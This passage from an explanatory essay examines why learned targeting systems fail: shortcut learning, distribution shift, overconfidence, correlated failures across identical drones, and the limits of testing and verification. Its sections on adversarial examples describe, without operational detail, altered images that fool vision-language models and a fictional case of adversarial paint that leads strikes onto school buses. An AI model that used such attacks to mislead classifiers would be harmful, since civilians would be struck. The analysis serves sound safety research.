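To find out whether models exploit this, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 different settings and tied each class of object to one setting, strictly in some versions of the data and loosely in others. As the tie became strong, the trained models got worse at recognising objects in the original test pictures but better at recognising them in test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training pictures. A model that uses the shortcut will therefore score well on a test set that shares the training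 set's flaw. If an army had photographed enemy launchers mostly with one drone's camera and civilian lorries mostly with another's, a model could learn to tell the cameras apart and still get an excellent score.

Stojnić and colleagues also found that randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, blurring some and turning others grey made the models much less sensitive to the traces left by both compression and cameras. A correction aimed only at compression also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Engineers can therefore do a good deal about this sort of shortcut once they suspect it.

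Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They began with 55,911 questions from existing tests, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that leads a model to call a sunny day rainy. The researchers generated new pictures with and without the feature, and kept a case if at least one of three models did much worse with it. They then tested 15 models on the 124 cases that remained.

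OpenAI's o3 answered 85 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but only 29 percent of the 124 original ones, where guessing would give 41 percent. That comparison exaggerates the weakness because the researchers chose questions that a similar model had failed. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, o3 scored 50 percent. The selection favours failure there too, though less directly. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

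Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16 to 42 percent. Further training on the generated pictures raised a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7b, from 35 to 78 percent on kinds of shortcut it had not seen in that training, but its overall performance fell by 14 percent. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that models' ordinary performance depends partly on shortcuts. If they are right, an engineer can't simply remove shortcuts like bugs, because some of them help the model most of the time.

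Yang and colleagues could look for shortcuts because they had a marked test with known errors. The search is much harder without one. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which proposes a method for such cases, calls it "an ongoing challenge" to determine which misleading correlations a vision-language model has learned, because nobody knows all of them beforehand.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, often too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker can make one by adapting the training procedure, keeping the model's parameters fixed and changing the input to increase the error.

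Researchers have known of the problem for more than a decade, and it persists in much newer models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all misdescribed the same altered picture. In one, all three took a panda for a dog. The examples were selected from successful attacks, so they show that the weakness exists in all three companies' models, but not how common it is. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also concludes that current models remain vulnerable.

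The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has catalogued attacks and defences, and says its report covers the limitations of some of those defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST says in the report that systems optimised for accuracy tend to be less robust against attack, and calls this an open research problem.

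Adversarial examples undermine a common assumption about testing, that a model which handles a picture correctly will also handle everything that looks the same to a person. Engineers rely on the same kind of assumption when they test a bridge at a few loads and trust it at the loads in between. Results from these attacks can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen, because an attacker searches for the one harmful change among a vast number of harmless ones, whereas dust or poor light alters a picture without any search. But a military system, unlike most software, has an enemy with good reason to search for such changes.

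### What a clean test record can prove

If engineers cannot derive the failures from the design, they can still run the system many times and count. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it was for the years without a nuclear war. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

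For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 clean trials, a force can claim a failure rate below about one in a thousand. To claim fewer than one failure per million engagements, it needs about three million clean trials, which would take 82 years at 100 live trials a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. For many weapons, one failure in a thousand may be tolerable, and ordinary testing can establish that rate. The difficulty is with rare but very serious failures, such as an attack on friendly forces or on a neutral country's aircraft.

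In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued that testing cannot practically confirm the reliability that life-critical software in general requires. Suppose a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, observing one failure would take an expected 10 billion hours of operation, which is more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

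They also asked whether engineers could shorten testing by repairing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises the difficulty.

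Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. Engineers can run an image classifier on three million stored pictures in three and a half days, at a tenth of a second each, but the bound requires those pictures to be independent, drawn from the conditions of use, and labelled with the right answer. A thousand frames from one drone flight count as little more than one independent picture. Simulated pictures are easy to produce, but a clean record on them establishes the bound only for simulated conditions. The bound also applies only to the system tested, so a team that retrains the model has to start counting again.

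This arithmetic also applies to ordinary programs, which Butler and Finelli were writing about. But an engineer can also read an ordinary program's instructions and show, for example, that a certain branch never runs while the aircraft is on the ground. Someone assessing a learned system has to rely much more on test results.

### Proofs about networks

For some small networks, engineers can prove how the network will behave, which is better than relying on test results. Katz and colleagues studied 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, among other things, that the networks they checked would always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if it was close and on a collision course. Such a proof covers every input in the stated range, including those no tester would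 have tried.

Each network contained 300 simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which of these two states each unit is in reduces the network to linear equations, which standard methods can check quickly. But 300 units with two states each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. The Reluplex method leaves the states open for as long as possible and splits the problem only when necessary, which in practice avoided most of the computation. The problem is still NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

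An annual competition between verification tools shows the progress since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test problems that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far beyond anything in 2017. It still calls network verification "an open problem". The test networks based on transformers, the design behind today's language models, have only two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification possible. Tools also tend to assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers, and the organisers had to write a rule for cases where rounding decides the result.

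Even with faster tools, engineers would still need to know what to prove. The inputs to ACAS Xu are quantities such as speed and course, so an engineer can define "the other aircraft is close" as a range of numbers, but nobody can define "the picture shows an ambulance" as a range of pixel values. The competition's image problems therefore mostly test whether a network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one chosen picture change slightly. Proving that it does is useful against some attacks, but does not establish how the network will respond to a new picture of an ambulance.

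One of the competition's problems, which involves a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures, partly avoids this difficulty. The problem's proposers joined the network to a second one that generates the pictures from the aircraft's position and heading, so that a tool can check the steering against position instead of pixels. The proof then holds for every picture the generator can produce, but it applies to a real taxiway only to the extent that the generated pictures resemble real ones. A similar arrangement for targets would need a generator that covered whatever an enemy might do to them.

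### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a trained model represent, and by 2026 they could answer some specific questions. Stojnić and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of vision models and found that it could often identify how an image had been compressed or which camera had taken it. Looking inside the models revealed a particular shortcut, which they could then weaken. The work on disagreement between vision models also uses a single model's internals, in this case to produce a warning.

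Both studies began with a question somebody had already thought of. A researcher who suspects that a model relies on camera traces can check, but neither method lists everything the model relies on. *SPELUNKA* attempts to produce such a list. Even with a complete list, an analyst would still need to know how the features combine on pictures that do not exist yet. Interpretability research can therefore reduce opacity by turning some unknown faults into known ones, but it does not yet give an engineer anything like the list of failure modes for an arming switch.

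### What can be foreseen

Kroll and colleagues argue that established safety methods can apply to AI systems, which they call "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They argue that people knew about the hazards behind famous disasters well beforehand but, for organisational and economic reasons, did not act on them. For example, some engineers knew that the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* were a danger before it exploded.

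Classes of failure can be predicted. Anyone fielding a target classifier in 2026 can expect that it will do worse in unfamiliar light, that it may have learned features of the camera instead of the target, and that an enemy will try to fool it. An army that has one of these kinds of accident can't excuse it by saying that nobody understood the technology.

One of their examples shows the limits of such knowledge. Developers built a system to identify patients who needed extra care, and used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend less on healthcare for the same conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but missed this instance of it, even though the cause was a single choice they had made and documented. A cause is much easier to miss when it is a pattern spread over millions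 of parameters.

Some of the consequences are also easy to foresee. A classifier that can answer only "tank" or "truck" can be wrong in only two ways, and an analyst can trace the effects of each through the rest of the weapon, as with the switch that closes too early. This does not work for a language model that writes free text, because its possible wrong answers are unlimited. But even with the classifier, the analyst cannot work backwards from a wrong answer to the circumstances that will produce it.

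Scharre holds that controlling an autonomous system depends partly on predicting its behaviour, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that operators can avoid them. The makers of a learned system mostly cannot predict those conditions. They can often describe what a failure would look like, and they can estimate from testing roughly how often failures occur in conditions like those of the test. But they cannot name the combination of light, angle, camera and background that will cause the next one. A commander who knows that the classifier is wrong once in a thousand times still doesn't know whether it is wrong about tonight's target.

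## Errors when the battlefield differs from the training data

A well-built classifier that errs one time in a thousand over desert may err far more often over snow. The same problem, called distribution shift, lowered image classifiers' scores on blurred and pixelated pictures. A war can cause several kinds of distribution shift at once.

### How the data can change

Each case a classifier handles has an input *x*, such as a picture, and a correct label *y*, such as "tank". The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any difference between this distribution in training, P₁, and in use, P₂:

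P₁(*x*, *y*) ≠ P₂(*x*, *y*)

The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same. Snow covers the ground, or the air force fits a new camera, but the correct label for a picture of a tank is still "tank". In symbols, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the input, does not.

Alternatively, the frequency of each type of object may change. An army might test its detector around a base where one in five vehicles is a launcher, then use it to search a province where one in a hundred is. Launchers and lorries look the same as before, so P(*x* | *y*) is unchanged, but P(*y*) has shifted.

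The meaning of an input can also change, so that P(*y* | *x*) differs from that in the training data. A pickup with a canvas cover may carry fighters in one war and refugees in the next. Target lists that people maintain by hand can become outdated in a similar way. Military Times reports that the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile struck in February 2026 was once inside a military compound.

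Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider changed meaning the hardest of these to handle. (Their full scheme also distinguishes cases where the input causes the label from cases where the label causes the input, but the simpler division is enough here.) They mostly set aside cases where several things change together, because these seemed rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. That may be reasonable for a bank's fraud detector, but in a war the first snow, a drop in the number of real launchers and a new kind of decoy could all come in the same week.

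### The same detector in two places

Changed frequencies are easy to underestimate because nothing about the detector or the objects has to change. Take a detector that finds 90 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of everything else, and show it 10,000 objects in each of two places:

| | 20% are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 1,800 | 90 |
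| False alerts | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 82% | 15% |
| Share of all objects judged correctly | 94% | 95% |

At the second location, most alerts are wrong, but overall accuracy rises slightly because almost everything there is harmless and the detector correctly passes most of it. A test report that gave only overall accuracy would hide the problem. To keep 82 percent of alerts correct at the lower frequency, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

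American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles faced such a change in Iraq in 2003, although the Patriot's software was not a learned system. The Army had expected heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. At that ratio, about one in 250 alerts from the detector in the table would have been right. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The failure of the Tornado's identification signal and the lack of communications equipment at the battery that fired also contributed.

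An engineer who knows the new frequency can adjust the detector's output for it, but finding that frequency is difficult. Tasche (2023) explains that unlabelled data alone are not, in general, enough to determine it, because different combinations of inputs and labels can produce the same inputs.

The detector in the table shows why. At the second location, it raises 585 alerts. It could do so if there were 100 targets and it found 90, or if there were about 189 and it found only half because the enemy had covered them with netting. The army would have missed 10 targets in the first case and about 95 in the second. To decide which is true, it has to check some objects by other means or assume that the targets look as they used to.

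### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result on how bad a shift can be. It covers classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Write ε₁(*h*) for the error rate of a classifier *h* on fresh data of the kind it was trained on, and ε₂(*h*) for its error rate in use. Then

ε₂(*h*) ≤ ε₁(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

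The distance *d* measures how different the inputs in the two domains are, counting only differences that this type of classifier can detect. Two classifiers that the training method could have produced may disagree at one rate in training conditions and at another in use. Half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates in the two domains for *h*\*, the single classifier with the lowest such sum. If λ is large, no single classifier of this type does well in both domains.

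In use, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of *h*\* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than in training conditions, where they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds proves the formula. For example, if a detector errs 4 percent of the time in training conditions, ½*d* is 15 percent and λ is 3 percent, its error in use is at most 22 percent.

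Engineers can estimate a distance of this kind without labels. They mix pictures from the two domains and train a second classifier to predict which domain each came from. The distance is close to zero if this classifier does no better than chance, and at its maximum if it never errs, in which case the bound permits any error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that the bound becomes loose when the domains are easy to tell apart. Desert and jungle are very easy to tell apart, so a detector moved from one to the other may still work, but the bound gives no assurance that it will.

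None of the three terms can be fully known before a war. Engineers can estimate the error in training conditions from held-out pictures, but only roughly if they have few pictures of the enemy's equipment. They need pictures from the war itself to estimate the distance. λ is harder still, because quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled data from the domain of use, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). Once fighting starts, drones can supply unlabelled pictures within hours. Labels take longer, since somebody has to establish what each object was.

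More training on the old data cannot close this gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains why using two possible domains of use that fit the training data equally well but need different answers. Suppose canvas covers on the pickups go with fighters in all the training pictures, and one future war keeps that pattern while another reverses it. A method that has seen only the training pictures must return the same classifier for both wars, so it can't guarantee a low error in each.

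### Recognition rates in military use

Journalists published the best-known accuracy figures for military recognition models. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

In these figures, "correctly identifies" could mean that Maven found 60 percent of the objects present or that 60 percent of its labels were right, and the table above shows how much those two rates can differ. Military Times also gives no rate for the analysts in bad weather. People see badly in fog too, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the model being a learned system.

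The 60 percent figure is not the success rate of Maven's strikes either. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the recognition models from the Maven Smart System, which displays their detections and lets people check the labels. CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 and can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but it gives no accuracy figures for either claim.

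The journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven provides newer figures. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is the clearest published military example of changed inputs, because the objects were still people and mainly the background differed. The models also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Fighting had created a kind of object that would not appear in a set of pictures of intact tanks.

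Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still making ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000 false detections. If the area holds 50 real targets and Maven finds them all, fewer than one detection in 20 is correct. Analysts can remove the false ones, but that takes some of the time the software was supposed to save.

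Manson also reports a case in which the software outperformed a person. Just before an American drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the team ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. Even a model that raises many false alarms may spot a civilian whom a tired person misses.

Manson's figures warrant some caution because neither the 70 percent nor the 30 percent comes with a sample size or a description of the test. Lawfare, discussing the book, found it hard to fathom how she acquired so much information, and people who built a system have reasons to be selective about what they tell a journalist.

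Models can also lose accuracy in civilian use, where nobody is trying to deceive them. According to a CNews report of August 2026, researchers at the Russian institute Skoltech reviewed more than 200 papers on using satellite data and AI to monitor fires, floods and droughts. They found that a model trained in one region can lose much of its accuracy in another, because climate, terrain and instruments differ, and that a more complex model is not necessarily more reliable.

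### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

A loss of accuracy would matter less if the system also became less confident, since an officer could then ignore its doubtful answers. In 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a test in which this did not happen. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but rated its confidence at 90 percent.

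An officer who trusted the system's 90 percent confidence would expect 10 errors in 100 answers but get 75. A rule to act only on answers above 80 percent confidence would probably have removed few of those errors.

Such overconfidence is unsurprising because a classifier typically converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes it was trained to recognize. If those classes are only "tank" and "truck" and somebody shows it a combine harvester, it has to divide the 100 percent between those two, and may well give 95 to one of them. Engineers can adjust the percentages so that answers with 90 percent confidence are right nine times in ten, but they do so using data they already have, and the adjustment may not hold on other data.

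Simpson's account is a spoken summary of one experiment. He gave no number of trials, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the errors. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Pictures taken from above would have helped with this particular change, as he said, but his team would have needed to know beforehand that it was coming. The program also stayed confident despite its errors, and it could do the same when conditions change in some other way.

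### An enemy who chooses the data

Unlike the weather, an enemy can respond to a classifier's weaknesses. An enemy who notices that the drones miss vehicles under netting will put netting over the rest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who had spam and network intrusion in mind, observe that an adversary can alter the data in use arbitrarily and so cause any kind of shift. In terms of Ben-David's bound, the enemy helps choose the domain of use and has an incentive to choose one where λ and its distance from the training domain are large.

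Each form of shift has a military counterpart. Paint and netting change the inputs. Decoys change the frequencies, and convincing ones also change what a given picture means. For example, if an army sets out 900 convincing decoys among 100 real launchers, a detector that flags 90 percent of real launchers will flag the decoys at the same rate, producing 90 correct alerts and 810 false ones. Moving troops in ambulances or school buses would change the meaning directly and put everyone else who uses those vehicles at great risk.

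Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a measurement, but he sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious motive to understate what they can do. His company, like the other Ukrainian drone makers Military Times spoke to, leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

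More elaborate deception is possible. In a fictional scenario in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), insurgents steal the code of an American targeting program and use it to design adversarial graphics. They paint graphics that the program classifies as harmless on their own vehicles and ones it classifies as hostile on school buses, and American analysts order strikes on the buses. Researchers have carried out similar attacks on image classifiers. Such an attack would cost much more than netting, which requires no stolen code.

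The enemy also controls much of the data before the war, because it can keep its wartime paint schemes and best decoys out of peacetime photographs. This is one reason to read results from peacetime tests, even large and careful ones, as the error rate against an opponent who isn't trying to deceive the system.

Camouflage fools people as well as models, but a human analyst may suspect a haystack with tyre tracks leading into it without having seen one before. An analyst who has been fooled can also warn colleagues the same day, whereas a model keeps making the mistake until someone retrains it. It is hard to say how large this human advantage is in practice, because the published comparison, 60 percent against 84, does not separate camouflaged objects from others.

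### What the remedies can do

The most direct remedy is more varied training data, which makes wartime conditions more likely to resemble something in the training set. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, attributes brittle models to data that contain too much of one type of image or viewpoint. Makers of driverless cars can add variety by filming more streets, but armed forces cannot easily film Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

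Militaries sometimes discard the data they collect. When the Maven team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. The team eventually obtained the data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports and buoys. But more data doesn't guarantee a useful model. Training one model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and in 2021 and 2022 the team narrowed more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

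Artificial pictures can fill some gaps in the training data. But 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues showed that a large gain on unfamiliar pictures can come with a loss on ordinary ones, a tradeoff that does more harm than good if the war resembles the training data. People can also generate pictures only of conditions they have thought of.

Retraining during the war avoids having to guess. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about her book, Manson says that in February 2022 the American models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The targeting cell gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. The models were retrained overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and then started to find things. Civilian analysts do something similar more slowly. In Kommersant's report, a Skoltech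 lecturer says that analysts usually build a base model and tune it for each region where the surface differs strongly.

Ben-David and colleagues' theory explains why even a little new data helps. Suppose training gives a weight α to errors on new labelled pictures and 1 − α to errors on old ones. The penalty for the difference between the domains, ½*d* + λ, is then multiplied by 1 − α, so an α of 0.75 leaves a quarter of it. But if there are few new pictures, a high α lets their chance features dominate training. The best weight depends on how different the domains are and how much data there is from each.

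Manson doesn't report the model's accuracy before and after the retraining in Ukraine, so her account shows that retraining helped but not how much of the lost accuracy it restored. A column of tanks stuck on an open road was also unusually easy to recognize. A retrained model needs new tests, and one night is too short to collect thousands of independent pictures with confirmed labels for them. Meanwhile, the enemy can change its camouflage again.

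Out-of-distribution detection uses a second program to compare each input with the training data. If the input is too unfamiliar, the system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a stricter version, in which a learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from use, and must either return a classifier with a low error or reject the new data. In Simpson's test, a warning that the pictures looked wrong would have been more useful than a confident answer.

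Such a check works best against changed inputs. It is weak against changed frequencies, because each lorry in the new province looks like the lorries in the training set, and against a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. It can also react to harmless differences, such as a new time stamp in the corner of the picture. If the whole landscape is unfamiliar, the check sends almost everything to the analysts, and an enemy who learns this can lay smoke to take the system out of use. Losing the system this way is still safer than letting it go on answering. A success rate measured on civilian photographs would be a poor guide to how well the check detects a new decoy, because moving from one to the other is a distribution shift.

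Commanders can also restrict where they use a system, which doesn't require improving the model. Manson describes American thinking about a war in the Pacific, in which civilian ships would have had time to leave an area and any vessel still there would be treated as hostile. Planners would then accept algorithms that detect a vessel without recognising its type. The idea is statistically sound. If 90 percent of the vessels in the area are hostile, more than 99 percent of alerts from the detector in the table are correct. If only 30 percent are hostile, because fishing boats have stayed or the navy's own ships have entered, roughly one alert in nine is for a civilian or friendly vessel.

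## Many units failing together because they share one model

An army that trains a model once and installs it on every drone gives all of them the same parameters, so they compute the same answer from the same picture, apart from tiny differences in rounding. If fresh netting hides a launcher from one drone, it will probably hide it from every other drone with a similar view. The error rate of one detector is therefore not enough to predict what happens to a fleet that carries a hundred copies of it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its copies can differ, but *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents running on the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors.

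Engineers generally treat failures from wear as independent, since one seal may leak this month and another next year. That independence is why spare hardware adds so much reliability. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions against automatically assuming the same independence for design faults in software. A trained model does not wear out, so its errors resemble design faults, and every copy has them from the first day.

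### One hundred drones

Suppose a force sends out 100 drones, each of which fails on 1 percent of missions. The table compares three fleets. In the first, each drone fails independently of the others, for example because of a loose connector. In the second, ten drones work in each of ten areas, and fog in an area makes all ten drones there fail. In the third, the only cause of failure is a condition that makes the whole fleet fail at once, such as a new kind of decoy.

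| | Independent failures | Ten separate areas | One shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average correlation between drones, *r* | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 8 in 100 million | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The correlation *r* is 0 if the failure of one drone reveals nothing about another, and 1 if they always fail together. For *n* drones that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is

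*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If each of *n* drones fails with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. With 100 drones and an *r* of 0.1, the variance is almost 11 times as large as it would be if the drones failed independently.

The expected number of failures is *np* whatever the value of *r*, so it doesn't show how likely many drones are to fail together. An official who budgets for replacement drones over several years can work mostly from the average. A commander who needs at least 60 drones to get through tonight can't, because the first fleet will almost never fall short of that number, while the third will fall short one night in a hundred. Testing drones one at a time doesn't help him either, because it measures *p* but not *r*.

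The second fleet partly addresses the worry about identical models, because copies that receive different inputs fail at different times. Spreading the drones over ten areas makes losing all 100 practically impossible. But losing ten or more is much more likely than in the third fleet, because fog in any one of the ten areas can cause it.

Even *r* doesn't determine how likely a fleet is to lose every drone. Suppose a fourth fleet has a hidden defect that disables every drone about once in 1,100 missions, while its other failures are independent. With suitable numbers, it has the same expected failures and the same *r* as the fleet in ten areas, whose chance of losing every drone is only 1 in 10²⁰. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for groups of three or more models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them fail at once.

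### Aggregate damage potential and mass fratricide

Scharre applies this reasoning to weapons. A flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, so he asks militaries to consider the aggregate damage potential, meaning the harm that all autonomous weapons of one type operating at the same time could do if they began to fail.

He compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy searches a wide area for hours but can hit only one wrong target. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One waits for a person to approve each strike, while the other could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If 50 of the fully autonomous drones carried four missiles each and shared a fault, they could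 fire up to 200 missiles at wrong targets. An operator who sees the first HARM or Harpy go wrong can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

Scharre warns that the extreme case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side's forces. He lists hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected interactions with the environment, and software errors as possible causes. A fleet could also do harm without firing. Scharre credits Borrie with observing that armed machines that no longer respond to commands would act like an accidental minefield, potentially over a very wide area.

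Ordinary software has already disabled a group of aircraft. Scharre recounts that the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down when the jets crossed the international date line. For a shared flaw to cause mass fratricide, something also has to trigger it in many weapons within a short time, friendly forces have to be within reach, and the weapons have to fire without anyone's approval. Scharre noted at the time of writing that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", so his warning rests on argument rather than a record of such accidents. He allows that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but argues that a low *p* doesn't protect a force against a high *r*.

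### Twenty-seven programs for one task

An obvious response is to give the drones different models. Engineers call the same idea in ordinary software N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. As with duplicated hardware, this makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random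 cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Two of the shared faults show how this happens. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180. The fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. That fault rarely made two programs fail on the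 same case, so a shared misunderstanding does not always cause a shared failure.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused these shared faults, because engineers had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

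Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, its designers accused some of the critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Their own conclusion, which concerned one small application, was that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures, like failures of a single program, would be too rare to observe in any feasible test.

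### The experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

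Majority voting still helped a lot. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while voting groups of three failed 131 times, and about two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

Voting helped less in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 percent. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or the wording of the request.

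Engineers can also build in differences on purpose. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into two formal languages designed to produce different errors. The rate at which pairs of translations were wrong in the same way fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one set of tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on another, but many identical errors remained.

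### How often different models make the same mistake

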